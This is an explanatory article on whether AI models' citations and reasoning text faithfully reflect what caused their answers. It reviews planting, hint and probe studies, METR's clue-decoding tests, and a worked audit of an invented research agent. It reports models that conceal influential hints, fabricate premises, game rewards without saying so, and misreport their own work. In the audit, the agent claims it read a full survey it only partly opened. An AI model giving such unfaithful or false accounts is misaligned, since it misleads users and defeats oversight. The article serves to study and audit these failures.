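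The paper's summary describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is the share of altered passages that Command R+ cited, and the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower. The figure also leaves out answers in which the phrase didn't reappear. The 273 cited cases are 39% of all 702 cases of this type, although the model may have cited the altered passage in some of the discarded answers too.

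### The same test with a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in its input.

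They also added a control, to find out how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For each of 371 claims from the NQ dataset, researchers planted words from the claim in a passage the model had retrieved but not cited. The model then cited the altered passage for 52 of the claims (14.0%). Without the planted words, it cited the passage for none of them, so the attributable rate is 14.0 percentage points.

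The zero follows from the design. Removing the words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to always output the most likely next word, so it gives its original answer again.

The control matters more when the answer already cites the chosen passage for another sentence. If we count citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases on NQ (84%) with the planted words, and in all 69 in the control. The planted words therefore made a citation less likely, although 84% looks alarming on its own.

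Commercial systems usually choose words partly at random, so a control run with unchanged input may still give a different answer. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 write answers twice from identical saved search results. In 15% of cases, the two answers differed on whether to cite a particular source. An auditor who planted words in such a system would need to run it repeatedly with and without them.

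### Four datasets and three search agents

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often planted words attracted the citation. The control was zero throughout.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
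| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's result at roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is one in eleven. They give a pooled rate of 10.7%, but the counts in their table (170 of 1,987) give 8.6%. The much lower rate for web pages suggests that no single figure describes a model.

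Training on correct answers didn't make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points but could have missed a smaller improvement. The result isn't very surprising, because none of the agents lost reward for citing the wrong passage.

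The agents had also learned to search for themselves, but in the experiment every model received the same five passages and couldn't search for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. All four models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Command R+. Larger agents that do their own searching might behave differently.

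Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That might work, but the model could also learn to ignore odd phrases at the end of a passage without relying any more on the passages it cites.

### What a moved citation shows

In the Heath Ledger case, the model didn't need the planted words to answer, because it had already given the same answer without them. Its second citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from. The first citation could still have been faithful, since two explanations fit the change in citation. The model may have answered from the article and cited it properly in the first run, then chosen between two candidate sources in the second by careless word matching. Or the answer may have come from training both times.

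The 14% therefore measures how easily matching words influence citations. It doesn't show how many answers came from memory, because a model that always answered from memory could still pass the test if it compared meanings carefully before choosing what to cite.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained part of the answer. A plot summary about Batman and the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" gives a reader some reason to guess the rest.

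This probably explains only part of the effect. When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages from unrelated questions, where they would usually lend less support, the original model's attributable rate was still 10.8 points on NQ and 7.6 on HAGRID. Across the four datasets, the rate for unrelated passages was roughly half to three quarters of the rate for relevant ones. Having people read a sample of the moved citations would help separate the two explanations, but Khan and Bhuyan hadn't done this.

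### How a model decides to cite

Looking inside the model might show whether it cites the passage that informed its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered each question once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. The model tended to follow its answer with the opening bracket of a citation when the document was relevant, and with a full stop when it was not.

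The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time, to see which parts affected this choice. No single part controlled it. Disrupting one especially important part removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one part typically brought back only 10–30%.

The model's tendency to cite seemed to depend largely on matching names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document in a way that affected how the model later represented "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was the same in both runs, swapping the internal values at the question's "Uganda" could restore or break the tendency to cite. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They concluded that the model may produce the citation through a separate process, in parallel with answering.

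Another experiment gives this some support. Strengthening the parts of the model that promote citing recovered more than 90% of missing citations with a negligible effect on the answers, so citing and answering are at least partly separable. But the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, which they would need to do to show that its citations don't depend on where the answers came from.

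The researchers identified these parts using one document at a time, so their account mainly concerns whether the model cites, while the planting experiments concern which passage it cites. When they strengthened the same parts on 6,808 questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The model also matched names from the question, whereas the planted words came from the answer. The findings are consistent with careless matching in the planting experiments but can't confirm it.

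Larger models' citations can also depend on how a page is presented. Selvam and Ghosh found pairs of pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page of each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version 0.5 times more per answer. The versions also differed somewhat in wording, and the model may have relied more on the structured one. The result therefore shows only that a page's layout and wording can affect how often a model cites it.

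### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to change a fact in the retrieved passages and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, wherever it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gave the false value and relied on memory if it gave the original.

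Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, but it wrongly cited two altered passages that gave the year as 1866. It did follow the altered passages when asked what year Apple made the first iPhone, answering 1967, which is false but faithful to its source.

Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four largest models still attached a citation to 89–100% of those claims, about the same rate as for claims that followed the passages. The rates depend on how implausible the false date is.

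| Distance of the false date from the true one | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject a date that is off by 150 years simply because it is implausible, so the small changes better test whether the model normally uses its sources. The 14-billion-parameter model also gave a third response in about a quarter of cases, reporting the false date alongside the one it had learned and noting that the source seemed wrong. A fact-checker would probably prefer this to either of the other responses.

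This test is easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still get the right year from a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved some of the rates.

The researchers also report that automated support checks could not tell which claims came from the model's memory, and attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true dates from the passages, though it is a real problem when the source and the model's memory agree. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had its date in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that followed the passages. A person comparing the dates would have noticed the mismatch, so the result mostly shows that these checkers miss wrong dates.

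A model may use a cited source even when it can produce the same fact without it, so an auditor can't rule out that use by asking the question without any documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value unaided for 220 of the claims, but its answers followed the altered passages on 191 of those.

Removing a passage can also mislead, because another passage or the model's memory may supply the same fact. *ContextCite* (2024) removes many different combinations of passages and estimates how much each passage contributed. When Abbas and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the model's memory. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one document at a time and labels it by whether the model cited it and whether removing it changed the output. In the paper's worked example, seven uncited documents counted as influential.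 However, the method sets the threshold so that about half the documents will normally count as influential, so the labels can't show how often uncited documents matter.

### Whether use matters if the claim is supported

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that whether a page supports a claim doesn't depend on which model made the claim. An auditor who required proof that the model used every page it cited would therefore reject many answers that readers could safely accept.

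An auditor who doesn't know whether the model used a page it cites can't predict what the model will do when that page is wrong or missing. A model that used the page is likely to repeat its errors and pick up its corrections. A model that only attached the page to its claim may do neither, and if the page disappears, it may make the same claim and cite another page that agrees.

This affects anyone who has to deal with a bad source. Suppose a medical journal retracts a study, and a company searches its stored answers for citations to it. Some of the answers it finds will have come from the model's memory and would have been the same without the study. The search will also miss any answers that relied on the study but cited something else. The citations are a useful place to start, but they can't identify every affected answer.

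A supporting citation is also weaker evidence when the model has looked for a page that agrees with it. Suppose a model remembers something false, and each of five retrieved pages has an independent 10% chance of containing the same mistake. A page chosen at random would support the false claim 10% of the time, but a model that looks through all five for agreement will find at least one supporting page 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). An auditor with access to the log can reduce this risk by reading the pages the model retrieved but didn't cite, even without knowing what the model used.

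In law, the cited authority is supposed to help decide the outcome. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to decide cases and name the authority they relied on. The models named the correct authority 67–100% of the time. But when the researchers kept the facts and asked about a different treaty article or area of law, the verdict changed in only 30–77% of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right, because two articles can lead to the same result. But a lawyer who uses the stated grounds to predict the next decision needs the verdict to depend on them, and a correct citation doesn't show that it does.

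An operator can test whether a sample of answers depends on the cited sources by changing a fact in the saved documents and running the model again. Most readers can only paste an altered copy of a source into a new conversation, where the model may treat it differently from a page it found itself.

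## Reasoning text that omits what changed the answer

Reasoning text looks more like a record of the model's work than a citation does, so readers may trust it more. Researchers test it in a similar way, by changing the input and running the model again. In a *hint experiment*, they add a suggested answer to a question. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, a full account of what caused the answer would have to mention the hint.

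### How a hint experiment works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are downloadable models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The experiment used 498 multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. The model answers it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, which the researcher has picked at random.
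3. The researcher keeps the case only if the second answer differs from the first and matches the hint.
4. A program or another model reads the reasoning text in the kept cases and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = kept cases whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint / all kept cases

Suppose a model picks option C for a chemistry question. A researcher then adds a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model switches to B. Its reasoning text contains an argument for B based on the properties of the compounds but no mention of the professor. Now suppose the researcher asks 100 such questions and the hint changes 30 answers. If the reasoning text acknowledges the professor in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded because the hint didn't visibly change the answers.

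Some answers would have changed even without a hint. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and 16 of those right on the second. If 6 of the 30 switches in the chemistry example also happened by chance, and the reasoning text didn't mention the professor in any of those 6, the true rate would be 12/24, or 50%. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to always choose the most likely next word, but ran each version of a question only once.

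### From biased prompts to reasoning models

The experiment goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts, they biased the prompts, for example by arranging the answers in the worked examples in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets this as evidence against a simple chain in which the question produces the reasoning text and the text alone produces the answer. In such a chain, inputs that lead to much the same reasoning should also lead to the same answer, but in the experiment they didn't.

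Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) was the first major test on models trained to reason at length, and it used six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training the models on correct answers raised this rate of acknowledgement only modestly before it levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning text less than 2% of the time.

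Young used the same kinds of hint in 2026 and found higher rates. The table gives two readings of the same cases, one by Claude Sonnet 4 and a looser one by keyword patterns combined with three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Cases in which it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
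| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options, changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.)

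With Sonnet as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion parameters per token, scored 84.9%, while the 32-billion-parameter QwQ scored 56.3%.

The top two rows of the table matter most for fact-checking, because an ordinary conversation often contains the model's earlier answer or someone's opinion. Sonnet judged that the reasoning text acknowledged these two less often than it acknowledged leaked keys or grading rules.

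These experiments also used wrong hints, but a user's suggestion is often right. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in 445 logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Rates measured with wrong hints may therefore overstate how often reasoning text mentions a correct suggestion.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, or 94.8% on the looser reading. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version may have changed, but the 74.8% and 94.8% figures come from the same reasoning texts.

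Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) explains the gap with an example. A reasoning text notes that the professor suggested B, then reports that careful analysis of the chemical properties also leads to B. The keyword patterns match the mention of the professor, so the hint counts as acknowledged. Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and it answered no because the analysis seemed independent.

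Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the model had chosen a different option without the professor's hint. Unless the answer changed by chance, a text that presents the analysis as independent gives a false causal account, even if it mentions the hint. The mention is still useful because readers learn of the professor's opinion and get an idea of what to remove in a second run.

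The choice of reading can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models on the looser reading, at 98.9%, and seventh on Sonnet's, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. For the professor hint, the two readings agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.06). The looser reading alone found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and Sonnet alone found one in 2.

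Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so the study can't show which reading is closer to human judgment. One of its figures also seems wrong. It reports an overall rate of 74.4% for the keyword patterns alone, but their rates for the five hints average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases. Young recommends reporting a range from several methods, which seems wise.

Zaman and Srivastava's more basic objection, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), is that a missing hint doesn't by itself prove that reasoning text is unfaithful, because the hint can act through the text without appearing in it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* makes a similar case. In the chemistry example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to examine B first and interpret an ambiguous property in B's favour. The written steps would then really lead to B, but the text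 would omit the professor's influence on them.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) helps to separate these cases by defining three properties of reasoning text. It is *sufficient* if it contains the information needed for the answer, and *necessary* if the model actually depends on it to produce the answer. It is *complete* if the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer once the reasoning text is known. With *P* for the prompt, *C* for the reasoning text and *A* for the answer, completeness means

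*I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

where *I* measures how much *P* still helps to predict *A* for someone who already has *C*.

A text can have one of these properties without the others. If the professor's opinion affects the answer only through the written steps, the text can be complete in this sense without mentioning him, and an auditor who checks the steps has a good chance of finding the doubtful one. But if the opinion affects the answer directly, every step may be sound and the text may have had little to do with the choice of B. A hint experiment that only counts mentions can't distinguish these two cases.

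### What the user gets to read

Many users see only the final answer, which may not mention a hint that appears in the reasoning text. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
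| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with a mention only in the reasoning text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a hint-related word.

That doesn't necessarily mean that models learn to hide hints from users. The prompt asked for exactly one option, and a very short answer leaves out nearly everything. The keywords also included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in text unrelated to the hint. Reasoning texts were typically thousands of tokens long, so they had far more room for accidental matches than the answers. The 55.4% may therefore be too high, although the search would also have missed paraphrases.

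Users of closed models often get a summary in place of the reasoning text, and the summary can leave out information that the reasoning text included. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only a closing passage about formatting. As an example with invented rates, if a model's reasoning text mentioned an influential hint 70% of the time, and the summary kept half of those mentions, the reader would see the hint in 35% of cases. When a summary doesn't mention a hint, the reader can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

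This also makes the newest closed models harder to study. They still follow simple hints, but an outside researcher who sees only a summary of their reasoning is partly testing the summariser.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Reasoning text would also be a poor account of what caused an answer if the model had effectively chosen that answer before it started writing the text. To check for this, researchers train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal values.

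In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to five small models just before the models began reasoning. They scored the probes on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of the two possible answers).

| Task | Probe score across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993–0.998 |
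| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning helped most overall. Writing out the reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65.4% to 89.6%, but made almost no difference to its accuracy on anachronisms. The models seem to have worked out many of the logic answers while writing, and many of the answers on other tasks before they started writing.

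Even when a model has an answer before it reasons, the reasoning text can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning text with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning with a mistake in it, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, even though the models didn't need reasoning text for that task.

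The researchers also pushed the models' internal values towards the opposite answer. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. This shows that a model can write false premises to fit an answer, but not how often it does so without interference. The same intervention rarely changed the answers of a model trained for reasoning.

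Much larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a monitor could infer it from the text. Stopping the model once the probe was confident shortened the text by up to 80% at similar accuracy, compared with up to 30% on hard science questions. The reasoning changed direction almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply, so these changes seem to reflect real uncertainty.

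For research agents, the early choice may be whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this choice with high confidence before the model had written anything. Pushing the model's internal values toward the opposite choice changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning text then often justified the new choice. If an agent writes that it didn't need to search because the fact is well known, it may have produced that reason after making the choice.

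*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model may not use the information that probes read from its internal values. The interventions are therefore better evidence than the predictions, though a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Cox and colleagues found that random pushes also changed some answers, but fewer.

### When the reasoning text has to contain the work

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues that hint experiments set the wrong standard. It treats reasoning text as a scratchpad for work the model can't do otherwise, and doesn't expect the text to include everything that influenced the answer. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing about it, but if a hint takes several steps to decode, some of that work should appear in the text.

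To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain answers to puzzles. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR also measured how well each model could decode a clue when it had to answer immediately.

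METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model could almost never decode immediately. In only three runs did the reasoning text plausibly omit both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue.

The result depends on whether the reasoning text must acknowledge the clue. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "7 + 8 * 2". In the reasoning text, the model claims that a dream contained an instruction to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and gets 23. This text meets METR's relaxed standard because it includes the steps of the calculation. The stricter standard requires the text to acknowledge the clue, and the models didn't reliably meet it even on complex clues.

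The reasoning steps may be enough for someone monitoring a model for dangerous plans. A fact-checker also needs to know where the 7 and the 8 came from, and the reasoning text gives a false source for them.

METR also built a detector that read the problem and the reasoning text but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It worked well even on simple clues, perhaps because an answer to a hard maths problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation. But if only 1 in 100 answers relied on a hidden clue, the detector would, at these rates, flag about 4.8 answers in every 100, and only about one in five of those would have used a clue. The two groups of runs also had different prompts and problems of different difficulty, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

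The models normally ignored many of the clues, so METR had to firmly instruct the models to use them. Expert prompters then spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing, and failed on the complex clues. This is encouraging, but METR acknowledges that training might succeed where prompting didn't, and that future models may need less written reasoning.

Dhoot found the same difference between easy and hard hints in 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed a hint without acknowledging it was well above baseline for simple hints and near baseline for complex hints that required computation.

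METR's argument therefore applies best to answers that require a chain of steps, such as a rate calculated from three tables. It gives little reassurance about simple influences on an answer. METR lists agreeing with the user as one that reasoning text may not reveal, and a preference for a familiar publisher could be just as easy to leave out.

### What an auditor can learn from the text

| Question | What the reasoning text can show | Better evidence, if needed |
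|---|---|---|
| Is the calculation correct? | The steps, which the auditor can redo | The original figures |
| Did the model misread a source? | Often the step where the misreading appears | The source itself |
| Did the system open a page? | Only what the model wrote about it | The log |
| Did the user's opinion affect the answer? | A warning, if the text mentions the opinion | A run without the opinion |
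| Would the answer change without a certain fact? | A guess at most | A run with that fact changed |

Reading the text more closely won't help much with the last two questions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested ways of telling faithful reasoning from unfaithful. With Qwen3, a judge model given only the text averaged 57.5% across five datasets, where guessing scores 50%. A detector that used the model's internal values reached 74.9%. This is clearly better, but it still leaves many errors, and outsiders can't get these values from a closed model.

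A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning given for it is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured whether each step depended on the earlier steps that were supposed to support it, and found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between this kind of faithfulness and correct answers. An auditor therefore has to check the claim separately, even when the reasoning seems faithful.

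### Changing the input

Changing the input gives the auditor a known cause to look for in the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a colleague called Jordan who stays late. The model judges the act generous, but when the researchers add the word "secretly", it judges instead that Jordan was taking credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy that caused the change, not still describe a generous colleague.

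The same method works on ordinary questions that contain no planted suggestion. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses it to find reasoning that omits important factors in a model's choice. It also cites earlier work by Arcuschin and colleagues that compared a model's answers to reversed questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each reasoning text could look sensible alone, but at least one answer must be wrong.

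Suppose a user asks when the town library opened and says he thinks he remembers it opening in 1962. The model answers 1962, and its reasoning text mentions only local records. The auditor runs the question 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the model answers 1962 in 15 runs with the remark and 4 without, the remark had a large effect that the reasoning text left out.

One run of each version would have been much weaker evidence. Even 20 runs of each wouldn't be enough to reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how small models follow hints, used 500 runs per version for two of its models and 200 for a third. With 500 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about three points.

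Deleting the remark also changes the length and tone of the question, so a better comparison keeps the remark and replaces 1962 with 1964. If the answers change to 1964, they depend on the year the user suggested. The test doesn't show whether the remark affected the search, the reading of the records or only the final choice.

### Asking the model again

Asking the model why it answered 1962 takes much less work, but it isn't an independent check. The model can cite local records again whether or not the user's remark decided the answer, so agreement between the two explanations is weak evidence.

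*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. It cites earlier work on methods whose explanations stay the same after researchers randomise the model's weights. Such explanations can't depend on anything the model learned, however convincing they look. Asking the same model again is a similarly weak check if it would give much the same reply whether the explanation was right or wrong.

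The auditor can instead ask for a prediction, such as what the model would answer if the user had suggested 1964, and then run that version. Unlike a repeated explanation, the prediction can be proved wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds on this idea with a test in which an observer predicts the model's answers to slightly changed questions, once with the model's explanation and once without. If observers are right 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation contains information about how the model behaves. An explanation that doesn't improve their predictions may still be a good argument for the answer.

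## An acceptance test applied to one AI answer

An auditor can combine the checks from the earlier cases into nine criteria for an AI answer. Most adapt what fact-checkers already do. The criteria about the pages the model opened and its own reasoning address problems that published fact-checks seldom have.

| Criterion | Record needed | Pass condition | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every checkable claim has a source | The answer and its citations | Each claim has at least one reference that leads somewhere | Software |
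| The source supports the claim | The cited passage, preferably a saved copy | A careful reader could conclude the claim from it | A reader, or software tested against readers |
| Primary sources | The source list | The source is the original record, or the answer explains why not | Someone who knows the subject |
| Contrary evidence | The log and a fresh search | The answer includes relevant evidence against its conclusion | Someone with time to search |
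| Strength of wording | Each conclusion beside its evidence | No weaker wording would fit the evidence better | Two readers working separately |
| Gaps | Search terms, sites and dates | "Not found" comes with the search and goes no further than the search did | Anyone with the log |
| Opened pages | The log | The model opened each page it cites | Anyone with the log |
| Repeatable steps | Search terms, saved pages, calculations | Another person can reach the same passages and figures | Someone who hasn't seen the conclusion |
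| Statements about the model's own reasoning | The answer, and reruns if anyone has done them | The answer labels them unverified, or a test backs them | Anyone for the label; for the test, someone who can rerun the model |

An answer can meet all nine criteria even if no one knows why the model gave it. The last criterion only rules out using untested statements about the model's reasoning as evidence.

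The auditor rejects a claim if the evidence or the log contradicts it, and rejects the whole answer if the main conclusion depends on that claim. A claim needs repair if a better source or different wording would make it pass. The auditor can also let a claim stand with a warning to the reader about what remains unchecked.

### Twenty claims about a bottle deposit

The town of Port Ellery, its deposit scheme and all the figures in this example are invented. On 2 November 2026, a user asks a research agent whether the town's deposit on drinks containers has worked, and says they heard that it halved litter. The agent answers that it has worked, citing the council's scheme rules and litter survey, an article in the local *Gazette* and a press release from the company that runs the return machines.

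| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Searched "Port Ellery bottle deposit" |
| 10:02 | Opened the scheme rules and received the whole page |
| 10:03 | Opened the *Gazette* article and received the whole text |
| 10:04 | Searched "Port Ellery deposit halved litter"; the results included snippets of the press release and of a university evaluation |
| 10:05 | Opened the litter survey and received pages 1–3 of 12 |
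| 10:06 | Wrote the answer |

| | Claim | Source cited | What the auditor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scheme began on 1 March 2025 | Rules | Supported | Pass |
| 2 | The deposit is 20p a container | Rules | Supported | Pass |
| 3 | It covers plastic bottles and cans | Rules | Supported | Pass |
| 4 | It excludes glass | Rules | Supported | Pass |
| 5 | Shops under 100 square metres are exempt | Rules | Supported | Pass |
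| 6 | Councillors approved it by 31 votes to 14 | *Gazette* | Supported, but the council publishes its minutes | Repair |
| 7 | The council counts litter at 40 sites each September | Survey | Supported | Pass |
| 8 | It counted 5,200 drinks containers in 2024 | Survey | Supported | Pass |
| 9 | It counted 3,900 in 2025 | Survey | Supported | Pass |
| 10 | That is a fall of 25% | Survey | The arithmetic is right | Pass |
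| 11 | The scheme has halved litter in the town | Press release | The release reports this for two beaches only, and the survey contradicts it for the town | Reject |
| 12 | The machines took back 2.1 million containers in the first year | Press release | Supported, but it is the company's own count and the agent saw only a snippet | Warning |
| 13 | The scheme costs the council nothing | Press release | The full page adds "until 2027" | Repair |
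| 14 | Shopkeepers have welcomed it | *Gazette* | The article quotes one shopkeeper | Repair |
| 15 | The deposit caused the fall in container litter | Survey | The survey doesn't examine causes, and the answer omits contrary evidence | Repair |
| 16 | Nobody has evaluated the scheme independently | None | The agent's own search results list an evaluation | Reject |
| 17 | Most residents support the scheme | None | The agent never searched for this | Repair |
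| 18 | Two nearby councils told the *Gazette* they may copy it | *Gazette* | Supported, and the newspaper is the original source for its own interviews | Pass |
| 19 | The agent read the full litter survey | None | The log shows 3 of 12 pages | Reject |
| 20 | The agent based its conclusion mainly on the council's figures | None | Nobody has tested this | Warning |

The auditor should reject the whole answer because of claim 11. Page 9 of the survey, which the agent never received, gives the total litter for 2024 as 20,000 items. Drinks containers were 26% of that, so the scheme couldn't have halved the town's litter even by removing every container.

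An ordinary citation audit would not show how serious this is. Twelve of the 16 citations support their claims. That 75% precision is close to the best model's score in Onweller and colleagues' audit, but the supported claims are mostly details of the scheme that the user didn't ask about.

Claim 15 takes more work to repair. The university evaluation found that container litter also fell, by 15%, in three similar towns without a deposit. If litter in Port Ellery had fallen by the same percentage, the council would have counted 4,420 containers in 2025, so the scheme might account for about 520 of the 1,300-container fall. A repaired sentence would give both percentages and say that the deposit may explain part of the fall.

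Without the log, an auditor could still refute claim 16 by finding the evaluation, but could not refute claim 19. For claim 20, the log shows that the agent's second search repeated the user's idea that litter had halved, so the user's remark probably affected what the agent looked for. Only reruns with a different remark could show whether the original affected the conclusion.

The answer does pass the repeatability test, assuming the operator saved the pages and snippets. Anyone could then repeat the searches and check the passages, including the ones that refute the answer.

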